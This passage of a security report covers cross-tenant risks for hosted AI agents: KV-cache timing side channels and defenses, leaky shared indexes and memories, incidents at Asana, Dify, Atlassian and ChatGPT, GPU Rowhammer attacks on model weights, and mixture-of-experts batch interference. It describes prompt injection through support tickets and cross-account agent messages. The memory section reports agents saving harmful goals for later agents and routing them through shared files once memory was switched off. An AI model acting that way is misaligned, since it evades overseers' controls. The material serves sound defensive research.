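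*Governing the KV Cache* proposes computing each salt from the customer's verified identity and a secret key that only the server holds, so that other customers can't work it out. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request. Salting stops an attacker both from guessing unknown text and from confirming text they already have. The paper contrasts it with larger cache blocks, which make guessing harder by forcing the attacker to guess more unknown tokens at once but don't prevent confirmation.

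vLLM accepts a salt with each request, but the feature is optional, and users of a vLLM server share one cache unless the operator supplies salts. The operator also has to control them. A client who could set another client's salt would be back inside that client's cache.

Salting doesn't work for semantic caches, because they match questions by meaning, and adding different salts to two questions doesn't make their meanings less alike. The provider has to divide the stored answers by tenant instead, so that each search covers only one tenant's answers. Salting also doesn't hide how busy a server is.

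Salting slows replies because users can no longer reuse each other's cached work. vLLM's documentation says that salting protects users without compromising performance, but this is true only of the salting calculation itself. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that giving each user a separate cache increased the wait for the first word of a reply by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured an increase of 44% to 46% for a 14-billion-parameter model. In their test of a heavily loaded server running a smaller model, the server completed about 1.6 times as many requests when users shared the cache.

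The users in these tests had a lot of text in common. Salting probably slows agents less, because much of what an agent reuses is its own growing history, which salting still lets it reuse. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that a small model on an A100 GPU took 150 milliseconds to start replying to a prompt with a new 2,119-token opening, and 33 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. If the legal software company gave each client its own salt, a client's first request would take about 120 milliseconds longer on such a system. Later requests would be no slower while the client's entry stayed in the cache. The first-request delay would be longer with a larger model.

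### Sharing only some text

SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, treats every new cache entry as private to the user who created it, then checks in the background whether others may use it. Simple rules detect patterns such as email addresses and identity numbers. A small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model classifies uncertain cases using the earlier conversation. SafeKV shares an entry only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if later use looks like probing.

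In more than 94% of the test periods, on average, an attacker could not reliably tell whether a sensitive text was in SafeKV's cache. SafeKV processed 1.4 to 2.7 times as much text per second as separate caches did. With DeepSeek-R1, a very large model, users in long conversations waited 118% longer with separate caches than with full sharing, and 34% longer with SafeKV.

SafeKV's protection depends on recognizing what is sensitive. Its categories mainly cover personal data, so a confidential contract clause that names nobody could pass as safe to share. Recognition also depends on context, and the small model's accuracy fell to roughly 50% on longer prompts, although a strong main model raised it above 90%.

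*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) records which user created each cache entry and flags an entry when a different user reuses it, without judging its content. Other users can still reuse the flagged text, but they can't match what another user wrote after it. If many clients fill in the same form, they can share the cached wording of the form while the server keeps their answers separate. This protection takes only 0.007 milliseconds per request because the system doesn't have to run another model.

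CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than separate caches for each user. It had no advantage when users repeated their own prompts but had no text in common with each other. Pennas and colleagues estimated that CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts containing secrets, compared with 96.95% for their own reconstruction of SafeKV.

The remaining 4% depends on the attacker's goal. CacheSolidarity doesn't protect a secret in the first cache entry of a prompt, or one that an attacker guesses correctly before any other user has reused the entry. Pennas and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by having a language model guess hidden words, and its first guess was rarely right. But a rival who already has the draft contract doesn't need to guess. The 96% figure therefore measures protection against someone trying to discover unknown words, and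 is little guide to protection against someone confirming a known document. Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation where users need absolute security.

*Governing the KV Cache* suggests a simpler compromise: apply the salt only where private text begins, so that all tenants can reuse a common opening. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the paper estimates by extrapolation that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing. Current serving programs don't offer the option. Someone could still learn that another tenant had sent the common opening, but if every tenant's agent uses it, that reveals almost nothing.

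### Delaying replies and reacting to probes

A provider can also leave the cache shared and try to hide the speed of a match, most simply by adding a random delay to replies. In a simulation for *Governing the KV Cache*, random variation with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success of one published attack from 100% to less than 1%. It had no effect on another attack, which was assumed to be able to detect a match directly.

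Alternatively, the server can hold back each fast reply until a miss would have finished. Chu and colleagues point out that misses vary in length, so the server has to delay hits until about the time of a slow miss to disguise them convincingly. Caching can cut the wait for the first word by up to 73%, and users would lose most of that reduction.

Yan and Zhang's Mirage applies the delay only after suspicious behavior. Since reconstructing a prompt takes many guesses, Mirage counts the different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive opening. By default, it answers the first at normal speed and delays the replies if the user soon tries another. It delays every word of a reply by the same amount so that the gaps between words leak no information.

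Mirage cut the success rate of three published attacks from as much as 92.4% to at most 0.4%. An ordinary user's first request after a sensitive opening took 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 during an attack. Yan and Zhang prove a bound on what an attacker can learn, provided that the detector works and the delayed matches closely resemble real misses. But their proof concerns attempts to discover a secret with many possible values. An attacker who already has a document needs only the one undelayed request to confirm it.

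Other defenses also leave an attacker time to act. In Chu and colleagues' tests, an attacker did no better than chance once SafeKV's monitor had made an entry private, but the signal was clear until then. Emptying the cache at the end of each session still left the two simulated attacks with success rates of about 20% and 10%, because an attacker can act during the session.

### Where the saved time goes

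Suppose a passport officer finds that the first traveler in line has already been checked. To hide this, the officer asks the traveler to wait at the exit for as long as a check would have taken. Someone watching the exit notices nothing, but everyone behind that traveler reaches the desk early.

A model server works in much the same way. It processes requests in steps, each with a limited number of tokens, and starts the next step as soon as it can while requests are waiting. If part of a prompt is in the cache, the server has less work to do, and every request queued behind that prompt finishes earlier by the full time saved. When Sun and Xiao sent a prompt with 1,024 cached tokens to an otherwise idle server, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

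An attacker can therefore test whether a text is in the cache by timing other requests that don't contain it. Delaying the reply to the matching request doesn't prevent this, because the match has already affected the timing of the others. To hide a match completely, the provider would have to make everything that tenants observe afterward the same as if the server had found no match.

Sun and Xiao tested a perfect version of the usual method of hiding cache hits, in which the reply to the matching request revealed nothing. With a single test, they could still detect whether a text was in the cache, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on both vLLM and SGLang. They did not test Mirage, but it seems to have the same weakness because it deliberately lets the server use the time saved for other requests.

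They then added other customers' traffic by replaying a record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure service. On one server at up to half its capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. At a quarter and half of capacity, the matching request's own delay gave an advantage of no more than 0.19 for a text of 1,024 tokens. In those conditions, disguising the reply would hide only this weak signal and leave the strong one in place.

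This result also undermines a feature of CacheSolidarity. To save work, the system can switch off its protection when the server is so busy that matches and misses take about equally long. Pennas and colleagues reasoned that attacks would fail then. But their measure covers only a request's own delay, not the effect on other requests.

Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on, after correcting a fault in the public code. They detected the first reuse of another user's text with an advantage of 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also created a new leak, because a flag changes how much of a later request the server can reuse. An observer could use this leak to tell what another user had sent, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

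### When the signal weakens

The advantage fell in some of the other arrangements Sun and Xiao tested. The table shows results for a single attempt at two levels of ordinary traffic.

| Arrangement | Length of text in tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests sent to the one with the matching text | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
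| Four servers, same routing | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One newer H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Sending requests to each server in turn works well against a single attempt, because the attacker's request usually reaches a server that hasn't cached the text. Repeated attempts still recovered part of the signal. Honest users' requests miss the cached text as often as the attacker's do, so the provider also loses much of the benefit of sharing the cache.

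Heavy traffic hinders the attack mainly by pushing the victim's text out of the cache. On one server running at three quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The attack also needs a brief interval with few other requests. Short texts are harder to detect on servers that process more tokens per step. On one such GPU, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.

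Even when an attack has a high advantage, the reliability of a positive answer depends on what share of the candidate texts are in the cache. Sun and Xiao calculated this reliability for an attacker who was careful to avoid false alarms. If one in a hundred candidate texts was in the cache, at least 62% of positive answers would be right. If one in a thousand was, the guaranteed share would fall to 14%. The attack is therefore better suited to checking a specific document that the attacker has reason to suspect another tenant is using than to searching a large collection.

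In an experiment close to what an agent does, a program answered questions using passages from Wikipedia, and the attacker tried to identify which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker, who knew when the victim had asked the question, was right 85% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Sun and Xiao ran everything on their own servers and tested no commercial service. They showed only that an attacker can confirm a suspected text, and did not reconstruct unknown prompts on a busy server.

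### How much delay would be enough

Random delays can hide the signal if they are long enough. The 20-millisecond variation from *Governing the KV Cache* still left the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98 on a server running at up to half its capacity. The delays vary independently from one reply to the next, but a match moves all the waiting requests forward together, so an attacker who times several requests can average out much of the randomness.

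To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every reply by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the test. That is 9 to 16 times as much time as the match had saved the other requests. Every user would wait that much longer on every request, although only some requests match text that another tenant sent. For an agent that calls the model dozens of times in a task, the longer delays would add minutes.

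### Why a benefit is also a signal

A better disguise can't avoid this conflict, because a tenant benefits from a match only if something the tenant can observe improves, usually the waiting time. Sun and Xiao turned this into a theorem. Let ε be the greatest advantage that any tenant within its rate limits can get when testing for a shared text. If *k* other accounts have sent that text, a tenant's expected gain from their having done so is at most

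*R* × *k* × ε

Here *R* is the range of the benefit, meaning the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If a tenant's wait can vary by at most 2 seconds, ten other accounts have sent the text, and the provider allows an advantage of 0.01, the tenant's expected gain is at most

2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 seconds

The proof replaces the shared text with unrelated text in one account's requests at a time. Each replacement can change the probability of anything the tenant observes by at most 0.01, since otherwise the tenant could detect the change with a larger advantage than the provider allows. After ten replacements, nobody else has sent the text, and the tenant gets no benefit from sharing. Together, the ten replacements can change any of these probabilities by at most 0.1. Since wait times span a range of 2 seconds, the average wait can change by at most 0.2 seconds.

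If ε is zero, the expected gain is also zero, however many accounts share the text. A provider that leaks nothing therefore can't use one tenant's requests to speed up another's replies. The theorem holds no matter how the provider schedules requests or tries to identify attackers. It covers tenants that stay within their rate limits and assumes that the accounts sharing the text don't reveal it through their own behavior.

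The formula gives only an upper limit, which loosens as more accounts send the same text. With 100 accounts in the example, the limit reaches the full 2 seconds and no longer rules anything out. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for text that only a few accounts have sent, which usually includes a confidential contract but not an agent's standard instructions.

The provider can still keep the saving for itself. Sun and Xiao describe a server that skips the repeated work but releases every tenant's replies when they would have been ready without sharing between accounts. The GPU would then sit idle part of the time and use less energy. But the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add a small pause to every step that might contain a match. In their illustration of a constantly busy server, the total pause time used up the saving from one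 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds and kept growing.

Sun and Xiao therefore advise providers that need isolation to use a separate salt for each trust domain. The legal software company would use a different salt for each of its two hundred clients. It could do this today if it ran its own model on vLLM. With a hosted model, the provider would have to accept the salts, and any gateway in between would have to pass them on. Sun and colleagues found gateways that dropped customers' identifiers.

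### When partial protection may be enough

There is still a good case for selective sharing where separate caches would be too slow or require too many GPUs. In Chu and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches more than doubled the wait for the first word, and a provider might need many more GPUs to make up for that. The benefit of sharing depends on how much text users have in common. Chu and colleagues found that 9% to 63% of the text in three collections of prompts could be reused from other users.

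Some operators mainly fear that an attacker will reconstruct prompts word by word. SafeKV, CacheSolidarity and Mirage all made this much harder in their papers' tests, and Sun and Xiao's attack does not attempt it. Partial protection may be enough where learning that somebody recently used a text does little harm, such as among departments of one company that could already see most of each other's work, or in an application that answers questions about public documents.

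The official record of vLLM's weakness, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), reflects a similar judgment. It lists a severity of 2.6 out of 10, with a complex attack and a low impact on confidentiality. But this general rating predates Sun and Xiao's work and doesn't account for what a particular tenant, such as a law firm, has to lose.

Operators can often get much of the saving without deciding which private texts are safe to share. In Chu and colleagues' test with a long standard prompt, sharing only that prompt and keeping everything else separate was slightly faster than SafeKV. This is probably the best compromise for agents with public instructions, because the operator knows in advance what it is sharing and a match reveals only that someone is using the agent.

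## Shared document indexes, memories and tool servers

Agents can also share software services. Two law firms might run their agents on separate servers with separate prompt caches, but the agents may still search the same document index, save notes in the same memory store or send requests to the same tool server. If the service applies the wrong access rule, or none, it returns one firm's text to the other firm's agent as an ordinary result. One agent can also influence another through these services, because an agent uses whatever it retrieves as information for its task, including text that another principal's agent wrote.

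### The closest match may belong to someone else

A document index ranks passages by how closely they match a query, not by who owns them. To close this relevance-authorization gap, *Securing the Agent* sets a condition with two parts. A search by user *u* with query *q* may return document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. An ordinary search checks only relevance. A better search engine still doesn't enforce the access policy, and may leak more when tenants work on similar subjects.

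The paper's two researchers, both at Red Hat, tested the condition on three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for something in another tenant's documents. Without access rules, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage that the user was not allowed to see, and with the rules none did. They also tried 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as a false claim to be somebody else. These retrieved another tenant's data 62% to 80% of the time without the rules and never with them, because the search software applies the rules regardless of how a query is worded.

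The rules added about 19 milliseconds to each search, including 14 to confirm the user's identity with a login server. The model needed several seconds to answer, so users would not notice the delay.

Who runs the software that applies the rules matters more. In the tests, the rules worked equally well when the customer's own program ran the agent's loop and called the protected search, but a customer could alter that program to call an unprotected search. Running the loop on the provider's server prevents this, but it added about three seconds to each reply and roughly halved the number of requests completed under heavy load.

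The result of zero leaks follows from the design if the server correctly identifies who is asking, every document is labelled with the right owner and the database applies the filter correctly. The tests confirm that the software works as designed, but they give little evidence of how often those conditions hold in a real company, because they used synthetic documents and a simplified login system. If somebody files a contract under the wrong client, for example, the filter will let that client see it. The study also excluded timing attacks and dishonest staff.

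Even a correct access rule can make a search miss permitted passages if the database applies it too late. Some databases pick the closest passages from the whole index and only then remove those the user may not see. This works in a small index, but in a large one nearly all the selected passages belong to other tenants, so few or none remain after the filter. With this method, the search found all the passages it should have in an index of 100, but only 0.2% of them in an index of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but an operator whose agents suddenly find nothing may be tempted to loosen the filter. The researchers recommend databases that apply the rule during the search, which avoids the problem.

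Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, trace leaks between tenants to the common practice of keeping the search index in one database and the ownership records in another. The two can fall out of sync, so a search can rely on outdated permissions. In their test with 50,000 documents, putting everything into a single database eliminated the leaks and made searches restricted to one tenant 74% faster. Amazon advises giving tenants separate indexes or filtering by tenant, according to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a security review of tool servers. Separate indexes are probably safer for tenants who never share documents, because a forgotten filter would not expose another tenant's documents.

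### Memories that outlive a task

An agent's long-term memory raises the same problem, but its contents are harder to label. A lesson that an agent has drawn from fifty contracts may have no owner, even though each contract has one.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. One scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the methods and settings that worked. A colleague later asks what the group has been doing, and the agent's summary reveals the first scientist's unpublished work. The agent had recorded whatever would improve its performance and could not tell which notes were safe to share. Similarly, an agent that negotiates for many companies could note that a supplier usually agrees to lower its prices, which the company that discovered this would not want its competitors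 to know.

When memories have owners, the service must check ownership on every route to the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service built to their own design. Within one customer's account, agents belong to groups, and an agent with a low trust level should be able to read only its own group's records. On May 30, 2026, such an agent could read another group's record by requesting it directly. The service had correctly identified the agent, but the code for direct requests checked only the agent's account. The operator fixed this the next day. In a retest, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

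The researchers report that the boundary between accounts held, but they ran all the tests from a single account, which weakens this evidence. The flaw would matter most to a business like the legal software company, whose clients are groups within one account.

### Contamination without an attacker

When many users share a store, something one user says in good faith can also lead an agent to give another user wrong answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asked how many patients there had been last year and explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months. The agent answered correctly and saved the exchange. A later user asked the same question but meant the calendar year. The agent applied the first user's definition without saying so and gave the wrong count.

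The researchers wrote 34 such conventions for definitions, data processing (such as rounding costs) and working procedures, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They then gave the agent related tasks from other users, using only tasks it had completed correctly with a clean memory. The saved conventions changed the outcome in 60% and 71% of runs on two hospital databases, and in 57% of runs with a workplace chat assistant whose users shared one history.

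These figures show how readily an agent misapplies what it has stored, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the conventions to cause errors and chose tasks where the conventions would matter. They also used only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

On one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On the other, which had a more complicated structure, 41% were failures that users could notice because the agent produced no answer.

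Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal preferences and local definitions from each exchange before the agent saved it. This cleaning reduced contamination in the chat assistant from 57% to 6%. With the hospital records, contamination fell only to 33% and 41%, because the agent's memory also held the programs it had written. The cleaning removed the sentence about rounding but left the line of code that rounded. Some conventions shaped an entire program, so there was no single line to remove. Storing fewer finished programs and writing new ones from cleaned task descriptions might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

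Agents can also influence each other through ordinary files. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents with harmful goals saved those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running on a different model. When the experimenters switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, explains that because each agent trusts the shared store, such material can spread faster than safety checks on individual agents can contain it. The survey proposes that saving something to a shared store should never silently expand who can access it. Under that rule, a convention from one client's session would stay with that client until somebody chose to share it.

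Some shared services, such as support desks, have to accept text from strangers. Willison (2025) discusses a demonstration against Atlassian's tool server in which an outsider filed a support ticket containing hostile instructions. When an employee asked an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent followed the instructions using the employee's permissions and could send internal data back to the outsider. The only access the outsider needed to the company's systems was the ability to file a ticket.

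### Why instructions are a weak boundary

If an operator tells the model whose data is whose, that instruction is just more text in the prompt, next to the data it is supposed to control. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into the same prompt. Only the model applies the security guidance in such an agent's instruction files, and text that arrives later can override it. A database filter, by contrast, removes forbidden passages before the model sees them, so the model cannot reveal them.

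*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested labels and instructions on agents that could see several users' stored preferences. The prompt named the user behind each preference and gave priority to the current user's. In one of the two tests, it also forbade copying other users' values into the final action. Agents still copied them. In confirmed cases, they did so because another user had ordered the same drink hot or preferred business-class flights. No attacker was involved, and the agents had no reason to disobey the instructions.

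*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that serve whole organizations keep information to authorized users. The test marks each piece of information with the users entitled to it, then tracks where it goes. Better system design reduced the leaks, but even leading models could not reliably prevent them.

Models also make mistakes when a service shows them too little. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports an experiment in which two customers of a simulated shop matched the same search. When the search returned the wrong customer first and hid the other, agents changed the wrong account and leaked its data. Showing every match reduced both errors, but even a partly masked list revealed the other customer's street name. A search that asked for the user's street and checked it on the server worked best. Agents then completed nearly as many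 tasks as when only one customer matched, and neither error was possible if the user was truthful. A dishonest user who knows the other customer's street would still pass the check, so a real service also needs a proper login.

### Whose permissions a tool server applies

A tool server can check a user's permissions only if the request identifies that user. Many agents call tools with their own credential, which has to cover everything any of their users might need. The server then approves any request the agent is permitted to make, even if the user behind it has no right to the answer.

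*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends credentials that identify both the user and the agent, so that the server allows only what both are permitted to do. The paper proposes this design but reports no measurements. A case at Atlassian shows the benefit. In 2026 a researcher tricked the company's Rovo assistant into sending out a private key. Rovo follows the permissions of the signed-in user (The Hacker News, 2026), so the attack could reach only what that user could access, not the whole company's data. Atlassian fixed the flaw that July.

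Reused sandboxes need similar care. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent runs code. Anything one session leaves there, such as a file or an installed program, is available to the next. Podala Narasimha advises creating a new sandbox for each session, because users can contaminate each other's work when a sandbox persists between them.

### Exposures on real platforms

In 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's names, billing addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's software saved time by reusing a pool of open connections to a data store. If a user canceled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could remain in the connection and go to the next person who used it. The fault was in a library that the application relied on, so OpenAI's engineers could have reviewed all of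 the application's own code without finding it. The problem lasted nine hours.

The clearest case at a tool server involves Asana, which makes project-management software. In May 2025 it introduced a server that let agents such as ChatGPT work with its customers' projects. On June 4 it found a bug that could show one organization's data to another. Nudge Security reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. The incident did not involve a break-in. The bug had existed for about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

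Asana took the server offline, corrected the code and had it running again by June 17. Customers had to reconnect by hand. In the notice that UpGuard quotes, Asana offered them logs for checking what had been exposed and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Deletion can be harder when an agent has received the data, because the agent may already have summarized another company's task list, saved it to memory or passed it to another tool. Deleting the original doesn't remove those copies.

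Platforms for building agents have had similar faults. In June 2026, researchers disclosed four flaws in Dify, an open-source platform that runs more than a million applications. Three could expose one customer's data to another, as SC Media's *4 vulnerabilities in Dify expose cross-tenant data* (2026) reports, and one let any user of the management console preview any document. Version 1.14.2 fixes the flaws, but companies that run their own copy have to install it. OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) summarizes an unconfirmed claim that a researcher ran code in other tenants' Rovo sessions.

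In September 2026, the security company Check Point reported a flaw in ChatGPT. Each account's agent ran in its own container, but the containers could exchange small amounts of data through an internal service they all used. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, an attacker could use this path to send instructions to another account's agent and have it hand over the victim's data. OpenAI has closed the path. Stronger containers might not have prevented the attack, because the data passed through a service that the containers were allowed to contact.

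## Corrupting or slowing another tenant's agent

A tenant can make another tenant's agent fail without sending it any text. On some GPUs, a program that reads its own memory heavily can change a neighbor's data, and one changed bit can make a model useless. Researchers have caused such changes on real hardware, even with error correction on. On a shared model server, one customer's request can also change the answer to another's, but only with certain model designs. Slowing a neighbor down is much easier because it takes only a heavy workload.

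### How heavy memory use flips bits

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in its own cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip restores every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row to read it, the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If this happens often enough before the next restoration, one of those cells can lose so much charge that its bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. The flipped bit may belong to someone else, even though the program reads only its own memory and breaks no access rule.

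Memory chips have a built-in defense that looks for heavily used rows and restores their neighbors early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

### Why one bit can ruin a model

Many models store their weights, the numbers they learned in training, in a 16-bit format. Five of the bits form an exponent *e*, ten form a fraction *f*, and one gives the sign:

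value = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

A flip in the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by at most a tenth of a percent. A flip from 0 to 1 in the highest bit of the exponent adds 16 to *e*, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311 and then dominates every later calculation that depends on it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. They found only eight bits they could flip in the part of memory they tested. The attacker and the victim took turns on the GPU, and the victim ran one of five image-recognition models. Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight reduced the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories.

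These figures come from the most damaging of 50 attempts on each model, each hitting a different weight, but the researchers rarely needed all 50. With one of the flips, the most damaging of the first eight attempts removed more than 99% of a model's accuracy on average. Two other flips hit fraction bits and did almost no harm.

The conditions favored the attacker because error correction was off and the victim's software used a memory manager that immediately reused memory another program had freed. None of the bit flips would have hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight. Lin and colleagues saw no flips on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

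Language models can be just as fragile, at least in simulation. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one carefully chosen bit makes Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models less accurate than random guessing. The changed weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a check for unusually large weights would miss it.

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* that the damage from flipping a single bit varies widely. They used each of five published methods to choose 64 bits in each of three small open models, then flipped one bit at a time. With the most damaging method, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on exam questions by at least half. In Llama-2-7B, only one flip did, though the other 63 cut accuracy by 10% to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, only three flips across all five methods halved accuracy.

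Some flips made a model answer nearly every question with a blank line, which an operator would soon notice. At least 14 of the flips in Llama-2-7B were less obvious. They made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, but its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. An agent with a similar fault might keep overlooking one kind of contract clause and still appear to work.

Both studies changed the bits in software. A real attacker can flip bits only in the memory cells that are weak in a particular GPU, and the victim's model has to be stored in those cells.

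### From wrong answers to control of the machine

A GPU also keeps page tables, which record the memory each program may use. NVIDIA's GPUs store them in the same memory as the programs' data, so a flipped bit can give a program access to memory that isn't its own.

The Toronto group behind GPUHammer demonstrated this on an A6000 with error correction off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) read secret cryptographic keys from another program on the GPU. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematical software, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the models' weights would not have revealed the change, because the weights were intact. Finally, they took control of the host computer.

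Two other attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, also led to control of the host. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. Both attacks needed the host's IOMMU to be off, but GPUBreach worked with it on. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach.

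### What error-correcting memory stops

NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error-correcting memory (ECC) after GPUHammer, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs*. ECC stopped every GPU attack published before August 2026, but it slows machine-learning work on an A6000 by 3% to 10% and takes up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

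ECC on these cards appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the GPU repair one flipped bit in the group, or detect but not repair two. Three flipped bits can look the same as one flipped bit elsewhere in the group. The GPU then flips that fourth bit, which was correct, and the program continues with wrong data.

ECC is therefore reliable only while flips are rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. The attack also worked on the A4000, A4500 and A5000, reaching about 378,000 flips per gigabyte on the A5000. In the parts of memory they tested on the four cards, the researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips that ECC could not have repaired.

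The researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because the cloud hosting the other cards didn't offer the option. With ECC on, they caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the card. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as another study of cloud GPUs found, the card would be out of service 22.7% of the time. An agent in the middle of a task would lose any work it hadn't saved elsewhere. Within 18 hours, the card had enough errors to qualify as defective under NVIDIA's replacement policy.

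The researchers also took control of the host with ECC on, after about four days of preparation. Detecting a double flip didn't prevent this, because programs on the GPU can keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds. The attacker was the machine's only tenant in this test, so nobody has yet shown a takeover of a neighbor's agent with ECC on. But an attacker who controls a shared host can usually reach the other work on it.

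NVIDIA published new guidance on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a group that coordinates shared computing for research, summarizes the guidance as advising customers to combine ECC with the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and review how they share GPUs. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. In GPUThor, taking over the host with double flips required the IOMMU to be off, but one triple flip allowed it with the IOMMU on. The Next Web reports that the researchers advise against sharing a physical GPU among tenants who don't trust each other.

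Large hosted models commonly run on server GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which use a different type of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM cards they tested, though a better attack might succeed. Server GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, without affecting other tenants. MIG's division of memory also blocks the kind of tampering that GPUHammer demonstrated. The risk is therefore greatest for a tenant like the legal software company if it runs its own model on a shared workstation card.

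### When another request changes the answer

A model server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, because this makes better use of the GPU. The other requests in the batch shouldn't affect an answer, but in some mixture-of-experts models they can, because the software limits how many tokens each expert accepts from a batch:

limit = *C* × *k* × (tokens in the batch) / *n*

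Here *n* is the number of experts, *k* is the number of experts each token should go to, and *C* is an allowance for uneven demand. If *C* is 1, the experts have just enough room if the tokens are spread evenly. Once an expert is full, further tokens skip it or go to a different one. One customer's tokens can therefore fill the places another customer's tokens needed.

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker supplied the other seven prompts in the batch. The batch had 96 tokens, so with *C* at 1.6 each expert accepted 38. The attacker's prompts changed the model's most likely answer from 2 to 1. They also caused an error in one of two other sums the researchers tried.

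The test was deliberately artificial. The attacker wrote everything else in the batch, put the victim's prompt last and could see the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. The researchers also had to add the limit, because Mixtral's standard version has none and is not vulnerable. The attack failed when *C* was 2 or more.

The same dependence can leak data. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack that can confirm a guess at a victim's prompt with two queries if they are processed in the same batch as that prompt. The paper examines one method of assigning tokens to experts and suggests that others may be vulnerable.

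A later system's exposure depends on whether it still applies such a limit across different customers' requests. The same model can run with or without a limit, so knowing which model a service uses isn't enough to determine whether it is exposed. Companies that serve proprietary models rarely publish such details, so their customers usually can't tell.

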